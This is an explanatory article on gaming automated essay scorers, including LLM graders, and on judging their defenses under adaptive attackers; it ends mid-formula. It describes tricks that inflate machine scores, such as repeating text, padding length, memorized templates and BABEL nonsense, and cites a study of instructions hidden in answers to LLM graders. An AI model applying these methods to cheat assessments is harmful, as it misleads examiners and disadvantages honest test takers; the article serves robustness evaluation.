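# Whether the defenses of automated essay scorers hold against adaptive and AI-assisted gaming

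## How essay scorers work and why they can be fooled

An automated essay scorer is a program trained or instructed to mark essays as human raters would. The idea goes back to 1966, when Ellis Page argued that computers could do some of English teachers' grading. Standardized testing has since become its most visible use. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, report that the Pearson Test of English relied on machine scores alone, while the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for graduate school applicants, combined a machine score with a human one. Texas uses machine scoring on its state school tests. A related program, the short-answer grader, marks brief answers for correct content rather than writing quality.

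Once a program's score counts toward admission, test takers have a reason to learn what raises it. Page foresaw this in 1966 and asked whether a shrewd student could simply supply the surface signs of good writing. Gaming means writing to get a higher machine score than the text deserves. How vulnerable a scorer is to gaming depends on what it computes, and the literature describes four designs.

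### Four kinds of scorer

The oldest design uses hand-built features. Developers write code that counts measurable properties of an essay, and a linear regression weights those counts to match human raters' marks as closely as possible. Page's system used 32 features on 276 high school essays, and its scores had a multiple correlation of 0.65 with the average human mark. The best-known descendant is e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organization behind the GRE. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists its features, which include counts of grammar and usage errors, measures of organization and development, sentence variety, word length and the sophistication of the vocabulary. According to Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, e-rater computed organization and development from the number of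 discourse units in the essay, roughly its paragraphs, and their average length. Writing longer paragraphs therefore raises the development score even if the ideas are no better developed.

Recurrent neural networks, which entered essay scoring around 2016 according to *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025), do not need a hand-built list of features. Their input is the essay's words, each converted to a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The network processes the words in order, updating a running summary, and a final layer turns the result into a mark. Training adjusts the whole network to shrink the gap between its marks and the human ones. Because this process includes no definition of good writing, the network can learn to reward anything that correlated with high marks in the training essays, including particular words.

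A fine-tuned transformer starts with a good deal of knowledge about language. Transformers are networks that relate each word in a text to the others, and their developers first train them on large bodies of general text. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) attached a small network to one such model, DeBERTa, to convert its summary of an essay into a number between 1 and 6. They then trained both parts together on 15,528 marked school essays, minimizing the squared difference from the human mark. But the human marks alone determine how the scorer uses its knowledge of language, so if longer essays earned higher marks, nothing in the procedure stops the model from using length as a shortcut.

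The newest design needs no marked essays. A large language model (LLM) receives the essay with an instruction, which may be a bare scale or a full rubric describing each level, and returns a mark. Studies disagree about what it rewards in place of quality. Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) found that AI graders of undergraduate work gave higher marks for length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found instead that LLMs overrated short and underdeveloped essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found both patterns in a single model. On one set of school essays, its marks correlated with word count less strongly than human marks did (0.47 against 0.71). On a set by English learners, they correlated more strongly (0.33 against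 0.18). How much a scorer favours length seems to depend on the combination of model, prompt and essay set, so a tester has to measure it afresh for each scorer.

Leniency may matter more than length in gaming, since a gamed essay is by definition weak. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a study of psychology essays in which machines marked weaker work more generously than instructors did, and stronger work more harshly.

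A detailed rubric tells the model what to attend to, but it may not fix these problems. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) tested a related question, whether models handle each criterion separately, in 25 small open models. The study compared good responses with versions that were worse on one criterion only, such as grammar, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. It then pushed the activity along that difference while the model scored a response. If the models handled grammar separately, the grammar push should have repaired a response with damaged grammar far better than a vocabulary push did. The advantage was about 2% of the effect. The result may not carry over to working graders, because these were base models without the instruction tuning that working graders usually have. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a separate mark for argument depends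 mainly on the argument.

Some systems combine the designs. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes a scorer for short written responses in which an LLM judges whether certain behaviors appear and a regression calculates the score from those judgments.

### What agreement with human raters measures

Researchers compare all of these scorers by one number above all others, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It measures the agreement between two sets of marks and penalizes large disagreements most. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The calculation squares the difference between the human and the machine mark for each essay, averages those squares, and divides by the average one would expect if the same marks had met at random:

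QWK = 1 − (observed average squared difference ÷ average squared difference by chance)

Take five essays:

| Essay | Human mark | Machine mark | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The observed average is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The chance figure is the average squared difference across all 25 pairings of a human mark with a machine mark, which is 2.8. QWK is then 1 − 0.4 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.86. If the machine had instead matched the raters on A to D but given E a 3, it would have made one error rather than two. QWK would still drop to 0.75, because a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss.

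By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as good and higher values as very good. Ravindran and Choi's transformer reached 0.87 on essays it had not trained on. The best of the older open models that Kucia and colleagues tested reached 0.60 when it had a full rubric and gave one overall mark. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies of LLM graders, with values from 0.00 to 0.97.

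None of these figures measures resistance to gaming. Repeating the five essays 200 times gives a sample of 1,000 honest essays, with QWK still at 0.857. Adding one gamed essay that deserves a 1 but gets a 5 from the machine, close to the worst error the scale allows, lowers QWK only to 0.852. A defense that caught the essay would therefore raise QWK by just 0.005, which nobody reading a results table would notice. Most research samples contain no gamed essays, because the writers had no reason to game a machine, so an easily fooled scorer may have the same QWK as one that nobody could fool. Ravindran and Choi's scorer, for example, achieved its 0.87 despite a marked weakness for duplicated text.

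### The construct and its stand-ins

More fundamentally, scorers can be fooled because they can reward features that aren't part of the ability being tested. That ability, the one a test's designers want to measure, is called the test's construct. For the GRE's essay on an issue, Beigman Klebanov and Madnani give the published criteria: a clear and insightful position, compelling reasons or examples, an organized analysis, precise language and command of standard English. A feature is construct-irrelevant if it can change the score but isn't part of the construct. Length is the standard example. Under time pressure, good writers tend to write more than weaker ones, but the test isn't meant to measure how much they write.

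Which features are irrelevant depends on the test. Spelling is part of what most writing exams measure, but it is irrelevant to the test that Walsh and Ivan studied, which asks students how they would handle a difficult situation at work or in a team. A scorer for that test should ignore spelling.

Page acknowledged that his program measured only approximations of the qualities raters care about. Perelman compares these approximations to shelves of books in a house, which are decent evidence that the owner is well read until owners learn that visitors judge them by their shelves and buy books just to fill them. The approximations correlate with the qualities among honest writers, but gaming breaks that correlation. Using human marks as the standard doesn't prevent this, because those marks also correlate with the approximations. Kucia and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.71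 between word count and human marks in a set of school essays. A program that only counted words would have matched that correlation, and its agreement with raters would have looked respectable, but a student could have raised their score just by writing more words.

### Scores that stay put and scores that jump

Researchers call a scorer overstable if its score stays high when someone ruins the text, and oversensitive if its score jumps on a trivial change. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found both faults in the same three neural scorers, which all had respectable QWK (0.74 to 0.78) on honest essays.

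To test overstability, the researchers divided the predicted score among the words of the essay and deleted the words that contributed least. After they deleted a quarter of the words, the transformer-based scorer kept 95% of its original QWK, even though the sentences were no longer grammatical. They concluded that the scorers processed an essay much like an unordered bag of words. To test oversensitivity, they searched for short strings of words that would change the score of almost any essay. Adding three words to a 350-word essay could shift the predicted score by half the scale. This happened partly because some of the effective words were rare in the training essays and had appeared mostly in essays with one particular mark, so the scorer associated them with that mark.

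To check whether a small change in score is the right response to some of these edits, Singla and colleagues asked two experienced raters to compare original and altered essays. Both said that the ruined essays should lose marks, except in some cases where words had been swapped for similar ones. For the essays with a few added words, they recommended a slightly lower score.

Oversensitivity lets a gamer raise a score with little effort, and overstability lets them get a high mark without the content that would normally accompany it. Finding the most damaging words required access to the model's internals, which a student in an exam does not have, so these experiments show more about what a scorer depends on than about what a candidate could do to it.

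### The BABEL generator

The best-known demonstration, the BABEL generator, needed no such access. Its designers worked largely from ETS's published description of e-rater's features. Les Perelman, a longtime director of university writing programs and a critic of machine scoring, built it in 2014 with three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard, meeting once a week for four weeks. The program takes one to three keywords and produces an essay that is mostly grammatical, full of long and rare words, and meaningless throughout.

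Four scoring engines gave BABEL's output high marks. Perelman submitted 38 of the essays to e-rater through a paid practice site for the GRE, and 16 received a 6, the top mark. Length contributed much to these scores, as 14 of the 16 essays had between 950 and 999 words. Cahill and colleagues at ETS confirmed the weakness on a far larger scale, generating over 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version, which had a new feature for coherence, gave many of them lower marks, though still well above what they deserved.

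BABEL essays and honest essays hardly overlapped on the measure of vocabulary sophistication. A human reader would take the BABEL essays' extreme values as a warning, but a linear regression multiplies each value by its weight and adds it to the total, with no check on whether an honest writer could have produced it.

Rare words do not fool every scorer. In the neural scorers that Singla and colleagues examined, several of the rare words typical of BABEL essays counted against the essay, and they found no support for the belief that obscure vocabulary raises scores. This is compatible with the finding for e-rater, because its developers built in a feature that rewards uncommon words, while the neural scorers learned their associations from high school essays. A trick that works on one design may therefore have no effect on another, or may lower the score.

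Candidates also can't run BABEL in an exam room, as Perelman acknowledges. He argues that the danger lies in students memorizing the same ingredients and adding them to ordinary essays. Cahill and colleagues concede that pure nonsense is in some ways easier to catch than an essay with a little nonsense mixed into reasonable text.

Developers have responded to such demonstrations with three kinds of defense. A coherence model checks whether neighboring sentences fit together in the order they appear, so that incoherent texts lose marks. Adversarial training adds gamed texts, labeled with the low marks they should get, to a scorer's training data. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues did this for short-answer graders in medical education in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*. An anomaly filter is a separate check that flags unusual essays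 and either withholds the machine score or sends them to a person.

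## Specifying the attacker and what counts as a successful attack

Whether any of these defenses works depends on who is attacking. An anomaly filter may catch students who copy a trick from a video but miss those whose coach has worked out what the filter looks for. Security researchers call a description of the attacker a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses of machine learning systems, recommends defining the threat model first and using it to guide the search for attacks. For an essay scorer, the threat model has to cover what the attacker knows about the defense, what feedback the attacker gets, how many tries the rules allow and what help is available.

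### What the attacker knows

Attackers can know more or less about a defense, and a simple length check shows how much that knowledge helps them. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, suggest flagging answers more than four standard deviations longer than average. Suppose honest essays average 400 words with a standard deviation of 100, so the limit is 800 words. A student who doesn't know about the check and submits four copies of a 300-word essay, 1,200 words in total, is flagged. A student who knows there is some length check will repeat less but has to guess how much. One who knows the threshold can stop at 790 words every time. A student who also knew the scorer's weights could work out what to write in those 790 words to raise the score.

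Hardly any student will see a scorer's weights. Testing defenses against an attacker who has them is still worthwhile, because a defense that holds against an attacker with full knowledge should also hold against one with less. The reverse doesn't follow. Attackers can also achieve a lot without the weights, as the designers of the BABEL generator did.

Studies differ on how much an evaluator should assume the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* finds no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and it treats a defense's success against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but far from sufficient. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, a study of instructions hidden in answers to LLM graders, assume that a student taking an exam submits once, sees only a final score, and doesn't know the model, the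 rubric, or the question in advance. They consider attacks tailored to a particular question impractical for most students.

Pearson's experience suggests that both positions are partly right. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes candidates for the Pearson Test of English who memorize templates, ready-made essays with gaps to fill in for the topic. Pearson released a model to detect them, but its detection rate then fell steadily. The researchers suspected that candidates had switched to new templates. Recent responses confirmed this, as did social media, where influencers and forums were telling candidates that the algorithm had changed. Each update to the model raised the detection rate, which then fell again. Pearson withheld the percentages, so the size of these changes is unknown.

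No candidate in that cycle had to understand the detector, because coaches turned many people's results into new advice. The student whom Li and colleagues describe is therefore a reasonable model of a candidate on exam day, but not of whoever wrote the material the candidate memorized. For a test that runs year after year, an evaluator should assume that attackers will learn what kind of defense is in place and roughly where its limits are.

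### Feedback, tries and help

An attacker who gets no feedback can only guess which tricks work. A final score some time after an exam lets the attacker compare one sitting with the next, though the question will have changed and the score may combine several tasks. A practice tool is far more useful because it quickly scores any text the attacker submits. In one of Li and colleagues' attacks, a program revises its text using the scores on a batch of practice questions, then reuses the best version on new ones. The number of tries also matters, because an attacker with fifty tries needs only one of them to work.

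The help a student has affects which texts they can submit. Measurement Inc., which sells automated scoring, plays down the danger of gaming by arguing that a student would have to be a sophisticated writer to produce complex sentences with inaccurate content. That was reasonable when students had to write the sentences themselves. Now a student at home can get them from a language model, and a student preparing for an exam can get a template from one and memorize it. Testing a scorer only against unaided student writers would miss both of these attacks.

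The specification should also state the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues criticize an earlier study for counting any loss of grading accuracy as a successful attack, since a student wants a higher mark, not just a wrong one. A student one point short of a pass needs a much weaker attack than one who wants the top mark for an empty essay, so the evaluator should decide how large a gain counts as success before seeing any results.

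### Fixed-set and adaptive robustness in symbols

Let f(x) be the machine's mark for a text x, and h(x) the mark that careful human readers give the same text. The score inflation is f(x) − h(x), in points. If a filter sends the text to a person, the person's mark replaces the machine's and the score inflation is zero.

A test on a fixed perturbation set starts with a collection of essays and a list of alterations, such as shuffling the sentences or adding words from the question. Writing t(x) for essay x after alteration t, the test reports:

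Fixed-set overpayment = average of f(t(x)) − h(t(x)) over all the essays x and all the listed alterations t

An adaptive test has no list. It considers every text x′ that the specified attacker could produce, with that attacker's knowledge, feedback, tries and help, and leaves out those that the filter flags:

Adaptive overpayment = largest f(x′) − h(x′) over all unflagged texts x′ within this attacker's reach

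Image recognition has a similar pair of definitions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) distinguishes a classifier's average accuracy on common image faults (75, counting each severity level separately) from its accuracy under the worst small change someone could tailor to it.

The first number can be near zero while the second is large. An invented example has a scorer with a duplicate-text filter and a strict coherence model, two essays, and four alterations. Each entry is the number of excess points the scorer awards.

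| Alteration | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passages, which the filter catches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled sentences | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Words copied from the question | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Rare words in place of common ones | 0 | +2 | +1 |

The overall average is zero because the one alteration that backfires cancels out the two that work. That makes the scorer look robust, but no student would choose the alteration that backfires. Using the best single alteration on every essay inflates scores by an average of 1 point, and using the best alteration for each essay inflates them by an average of 2. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends the per-essay calculation, which means finding the best attack on each input and then averaging. It defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified and with knowledge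 of it.

Even 2 points may be too low, because the table contains only attacks that someone had already thought of. A student who repeated the same ideas in different words might get past the duplicate filter and gain more than any row shows. Developers who choose defenses to stop the listed attacks make the underestimate worse, since they push the unearned points from those attacks toward zero and may leave the unearned points from other attacks unchanged.

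*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes attackers who can choose their starting point from those who must work from an example drawn from the ordinary data. Tests on altered essays usually assume the second kind, since they take honest essays and pad or damage them. A student in an exam, however, starts with a blank page and can write something that no alteration of an honest essay would produce.

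Nobody can compute the maximum in the adaptive definition, because there are far too many possible texts to check. Searchers in a real test can report only the largest excess score they found, and the true maximum may be higher. A text that beats the defense proves a weakness, but a failed search is weaker evidence that the defense holds, and its value depends on how hard and how cleverly the searchers tried.

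### Why people must mark the altered text again

Both formulas use the human mark for the altered text, not for the original. Many studies of other systems do not relabel the altered input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) notes that work on random corruptions commonly assumes that the corrupted input keeps its original label. That is reasonable for a photograph, since a slightly grainy picture of a cat still shows a cat. But adding a sentence to an essay may improve it, and putting its paragraphs out of order probably makes it worse.

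An error can be judged against the true label of the altered input or against the label of the original input, and the choice matters even in simple mathematical cases. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) analyzes a class of logical rules and finds that the number of changes an adversary needs can differ greatly between the two definitions.

Walsh and Ivan's experiments with their scorer for situational tests show how a gain might be real. They added one formulaic sentence, of the kind candidates memorize, to each of 545 responses, and the mean machine score rose from 3.11 to 3.28. They attribute the rise to new and meaningful information in the sentence. Suppose they are right, and the machine now gives a 4 to a response that both it and human readers had scored 3. If the sentence adds a relevant behavior and the readers also give a 4, the student has gained a point and the machine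 still agrees with the readers. If the readers give no credit for a stock phrase, the machine's score is a full point too high. Only the machine scored the altered responses, so the experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a short essay deserves a 2 and the machine gives it a 2. The student then repeats its paragraphs several times, and the machine's mark rises to 6. Human readers still give the essay a 2 because the repetition tells them nothing new, so the entire 4-point gain is only apparent. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the National Council of Teachers of English, reports similar cases in which some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got the top mark of 6 from e-rater and very low marks from human readers.

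A drop in the machine score can also be misleading. When Walsh and Ivan duplicated whole responses, the mean machine score fell from 3.11 to 2.82. If human readers would have taken off a full point for the duplication, that penalty was too small.

Human marks are the best standard available, but they contain errors. An adaptive test increases the effect of these errors because it keeps whichever text has the largest gap between the machine's score and the human mark. Some of the selected texts will have a large gap because a harsh reader marked them. New readers who don't know which texts were selected should therefore mark them again before anyone reports how much the machine overscored them.

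Templates are hard for human raters to spot. Samant and colleagues report that a rater seeing a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and recognizes it only after seeing nearly the same words in several essays. When Pearson had raters judge whether each of 4,000 responses contained templated text, two readings agreed 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.446. The human mark for a templated essay thus depends on what else the rater has read recently. Evaluators who include templates in a test need to show raters several essays from the same template or tell them what to look for.

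What counts as a successful attack also depends on what the readers should be judging. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) defines gaming as any construct-irrelevant strategy that misrepresents or obscures a test taker's true ability, a definition Samant and colleagues quote. Under that definition, a student who memorizes someone else's excellent essay is gaming the test even if every reader would give it full marks. In this case f − h is zero, because the text deserves its mark even though the student doesn't. Measuring f − h can't detect borrowed work, so an exam board that worries about it needs a separate test of authorship.

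### Experts who set out to fool e-rater

An early experiment at ETS had most of these elements. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited people to trick the scorer. The team's own summary appears in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a collection edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014). The team described e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, they asked every participant to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why each trick should work.

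Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing assessment specialists, sent in 63 essays. Two trained readers marked every essay using the ordinary GRE criteria. The readers knew the study's general purpose but not what each writer was trying to do, so they had no reason to mark down the essays meant to score too high. The researchers then compared e-rater's mark with the average of the two readers' marks.

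Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. The writers did much worse at making e-rater too harsh, succeeding with 10 of 24, and they made no prediction for the other nine essays. The 26 successes were of very different sizes:

| Overpayment by e-rater | Essays |
|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 |
| 2 to 3 points | 5 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 |
| 0.5 points | 6 |

The half-point cases are weak evidence. When two readers differ by one point, their average is halfway between two whole marks, so a machine that gives only whole marks must differ from it by at least half a point. Excluding those six cases, the writers succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts, which is still a poor result for the scorer.

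The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. A variant, also among the most effective, was to repeat one paragraph with a few words changed and the sentences reordered. Other writers got undeserved marks for illogical or rambling essays, as long as the essays had relevant vocabulary, complex sentences or other features that raised e-rater's score.

E-rater agreed less with the human readers on this sample than it would on honest essays. The two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, while e-rater's correlated at only 0.42 and 0.37 with theirs. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not evaluate writing accurately as the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

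The 87% success rate isn't an estimate of how often candidates would succeed, because the writers were mostly experts and had volunteered. But a determined attacker today might do better than they did, since they had no language model and couldn't revise their essays after seeing a score.

Powers and colleagues report that, as a result of the study, later versions of e-rater flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human raters. The flag addresses the attack that worked best in 2001, but the study can't show that the improved system is robust, because the study's writers didn't know about the flag. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* states the general rule that once developers modify a defense, an adaptive attack has to take the new version into account. In a repeat of the experiment, researchers would tell the writers about the flag, and some might then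 try something like the variant with reworded, reordered paragraphs.

### Measuring susceptibility without human readers

Briefing experts and paying readers is slow, and a testing company may want a cheaper check before it launches a scorer. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a framework for that purpose and tried it on open-source short-answer graders from a public competition. The later patent, with both of them among its inventors, sets out a measure called score lift. A program alters a batch of real answers, the machine marks them before and after, and the lift is the average change:

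Score lift = average of f(t(x)) − f(x) over all the answers x

The patent also defines a stronger version, which tries combinations of alterations at different strengths and reports the one with the largest lift. In its example, a program could repeat an answer up to twice, add up to 30 words from the question and add up to 30 academic words, with several settings for each. The program tried the resulting 54 combinations, including the one that changes nothing, on three scoring engines and ten questions.

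The maximum gain was much larger than the gain from the single alteration. On the weakest engine, repeating answers twice raised scores by an average of only 0.18 points, while the best combinations raised the average by more than 1 point on four of the ten questions. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because 0.18 is an average for the whole engine and the larger figures come from its worst questions. Still, an evaluator who had tested only repetition would have badly underestimated how much scores could be raised.

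This procedure lies between the two definitions above. It searches for the attacker's best choice, but only within a fixed set of alterations, and it applies one combination to all the answers to a question instead of choosing the best for each. It also leaves out h. That is tolerable for pasted-in words, because a reader is unlikely to award a point for a list of vocabulary, but not for alterations that could add content, such as a relevant sentence from a language model. Higgins and colleagues' procedure can therefore show a company where a scorer looks weak, but only human readers can establish how much of the score increase is undeserved.

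### Exams, practice tools and homework

The same scorer faces different attackers in different places.

| | Proctored exam | Online practice tool | Homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What coaches and forums have worked out | What the user infers from scores | Often the rubric, and past marks |
| Feedback | A final score, later | A score for each essay | A mark for each assignment |
| Tries | One per sitting | Many | Usually one |
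| Help | Memory | Anything, including a language model | Anything the teacher can't prevent |

Proctoring prevents test-takers from using a language model during the exam, and in some exams the attacker also has to get past human readers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), the state sent answers to human readers when the scoring engine had low confidence in its score. To avoid human review, an attack on such a system has to produce text that the engine scores both highly and with enough confidence, which may rule out the cruder kinds of nonsense.

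A student can submit homework only once but has time to prepare it. The student can ask another language model to mark many drafts and submit the one it scores highest, without needing access to the teacher's grader. How well this works depends on how similarly the two models mark. An evaluator can measure the attack's success by including a substitute grader among the attacker's tools.

A practice tool can help people game a real exam that uses the same scorer, as the GRE did with the practice site through which Perelman reached e-rater. Anyone could use such a tool to learn which writing habits raise scores, then rely on them in the exam, where they get one try and no feedback. The tool's owner may see little reason to defend it, since fooling it gains nothing in itself. An evaluator testing a scorer for a proctored exam should therefore let the attackers prepare at home with a language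 model and any public practice tool, and take both away only when they sit down to write.

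## What tests on fixed sets of altered essays show

Most published evidence on gaming comes from tests on fixed sets of altered responses, but not all of these tests measure whether the alterations can earn a student a higher score. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a short-answer grader against typing errors, synonyms and inserted words, and found that synonyms reduced its accuracy the most. The two failures it examines closely are correct answers that the grader rejected. Students gain nothing from such errors, so the test is weak evidence about gaming.

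### A toolkit for essay scorers

The practice of comparing scores before and after an alteration is at least as old as Higgins and Heilman's framework of 2014. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, turned it into a general kit for essay scorers, formally published in 2022, and urged researchers to report its results alongside QWK. The kit has 15 alterations:

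| Operation | Alterations |
|---|---|
| Add | Encyclopedia sentences on the topic, encyclopedia sentences off the topic, repeated sentences, song lyrics, speeches, sentences from the reading passage, true facts, false facts |
| Delete | The opening, the ending, random sentences |
| Modify | Grammar errors, ill-fitting synonyms, shuffled sentences |
| Generate | A complete BABEL essay |

The tester sets how much of the essay to change, up to 25%, and whether to change the start, middle or end. Some runs kept the essay to its original length after an addition, while others let it grow. Letting it grow increased the share of essays that gained marks, by an average of 12% for additions at the start and 7% for those at the end. The extra length itself therefore seems to have earned marks.

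Kabra and colleagues used the kit to test one feature-based scorer and four neural ones on 2,600 school essays from ASAP, a public competition data set. For each test, they report the shares of essays whose scores rose and fell, the average sizes of the rises and of the falls, and the standard deviation of the change.

Score increases and decreases should be reported separately because they can cancel out in an average. One neural scorer raised the scores of 49.2% of altered essays by an average of 23.5% of the score range and lowered the rest by about as much. The average change across all the essays was therefore about −0.4% of the range (0.492 × 23.5 − 0.508 × 23.5). That figure alone would make the scorer look unaffected by the alterations, although about half the students would have gained an average of 1.2 points on a 1–6 scale.

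The five scorers differed widely. The feature-based one raised the scores of about 80% of altered essays, including 83% of those with deliberately broken grammar. A recurrent network raised the scores of only 8.6% of the essays with added text. The newest scorer used BERT, an early transformer, and its designers had strengthened it with shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays. It still placed BABEL essays between 87% and 97% of the way up the scale on all eight exam questions. Another network, with built-in features for coherence, placed them only 20% to 40% of the way up. However, the comparison includes no scores for honest essays, so that network may have given lower scores to all essays.

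### What human readers noticed

Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to mark altered essays. One group saw the original essay with its score, and the other marked both versions. Raters who thought the two versions deserved different marks chose reasons from a list. The paper's summary is that every rater marked the altered essays lower, but its own figures show less agreement:

| Alteration | Raters who marked it lower | Raters who marked it higher | Average drop in score | Main reasons for the drop |
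|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled sentences | 68.6% | 14.5% | 24.2% | Transitions, organization, relevance |
| Repeated sentences | 71.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% | Organization, relevance, repetition |
| False facts | 79.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | Relevance, organization |
| True facts | 88.6% | 8.6% | 29.2% | Relevance, readability |
| Grammar errors | 91.3% | 6.2% | 39.5% | Grammar, conventions, readability |
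| Song lyrics | 91.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% | Relevance, organization, grammar |

The survey covered two more alterations, on-topic encyclopedia sentences and random deletions. It reports identical figures for both, which may be a copying error.

Nearly a third of raters did not mark down the shuffled essays, so a machine score that doesn't change after shuffling isn't always a clear mistake. Repetition lowered an essay's score less than any other alteration. The gap between people and machines is probably smaller across the whole toolkit, because Kabra and colleagues chose the survey cases partly for how much machines had raised their scores.

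### A transformer that rewards repetition

Ravindran and Choi used a shorter list of alterations on a more modern scorer, the fine-tuned DeBERTa model with a QWK of 0.87. Their 10,356 test essays came from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12. On the 1–6 scale, the average changes were:

| Alteration | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Whole text twice | +0.93 |
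| Whole text three times | +1.28 |
| Ornate, topic-free passage at the end | −0.05 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
| Ten words typical of low-scoring essays | −0.13 |
| Spans between line breaks in random order | −0.06 |
| All words in random order | −2.10 |

Doubling the text raised nearly 80% of essays by at least one point after rounding. Tripling it raised about 50% by one point and 40% by two, and very few essays lost marks. The gain also depended on the mark that human raters had given the original:

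| Human mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after doubling | +0.82 | +0.91 | +0.99 | +1.04 | +0.78 | +0.27 |
| Change after tripling | +1.12 | +1.42 | +1.49 | +1.33 | +0.71 | +0.01 |

Essays at the top of the scale had almost no room to rise, so the overall average understates the gains for students who had the most to gain. If the machine's original scores matched the raters', an essay that deserved a 2 would score 3.42 when its text was repeated three times, higher than an unaltered essay that deserved a 3. As Ravindran and Choi point out, many decisions depend on telling adequate essays from proficient ones, and copying raised scores most in that range.

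No human raters marked the altered essays, so the machine may have overscored them by more than the gain in its scores. If readers took off 15.6%, as the raters in the earlier survey did for repeated sentences, an essay that deserved a 3 would deserve about 2.5 after tripling, while the machine gave it about 4.5.

The small changes are harder to interpret. Ravindran and Choi take the change of −0.06 after reordering to mean that the scorer is insensitive to the order of an argument. But the change could also be small because the alteration moved only whole spans between line breaks, which left any essay typed as one block unchanged. They don't report how many essays were like that. Scrambling the words lowered the best essays' scores by more than four points, so the scorer was certainly sensitive to word order, unlike the scorers that Singla and colleagues found to treat essays almost as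 unordered bags of words.

Words typical of weak essays, many of them misspellings, had nearly the same small effect on scores as words typical of strong essays. The scorer seems to have given little weight to out-of-place words, whether they usually appear in strong or weak essays.

This model could take in 24,528 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest essay had 1,902, so it processed every copy. A scorer that cuts off long texts might not process the copies, and would then appear immune to duplication even if it had learned to reward length.

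### Why longer essays earned more

One possible explanation for the effect of length is that longer essays also tend to get higher marks from humans. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, found an average correlation between length and human marks of 0.70 in ASAP and 0.59 in a set of essays from TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants.

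They then built two versions of a simple recurrent network. The first averaged the network's outputs over the words of the essay, which largely removes the effect of length. The second added up the outputs and divided by the average essay length for that exam question, so longer essays produced larger totals. On ASAP, this change raised QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as the 0.764 that more elaborate networks reached. It brought no improvement on the TOEFL essays. Much of the apparent progress on ASAP could therefore have come from a better use of length.

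A pretrained transformer gained almost nothing from the same change, going from 0.766 to 0.767 on ASAP. Jeon and Strube took this as evidence that such models learn about language itself. Ravindran and Choi later showed that a pretrained transformer can still reward length heavily. Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, found that their short-answer grader usually rejected answers that lacked meaning or grammar, but had also learned that longer answers tended to be correct.

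To counter length, Jeon and Strube gave the network three extra numbers, which measure how far an essay's mix of words is from that of low-, middle- and high-scoring essays. For each group the measure is:

Distance = sum over words w of p(w) × log(p(w) ÷ q(w))

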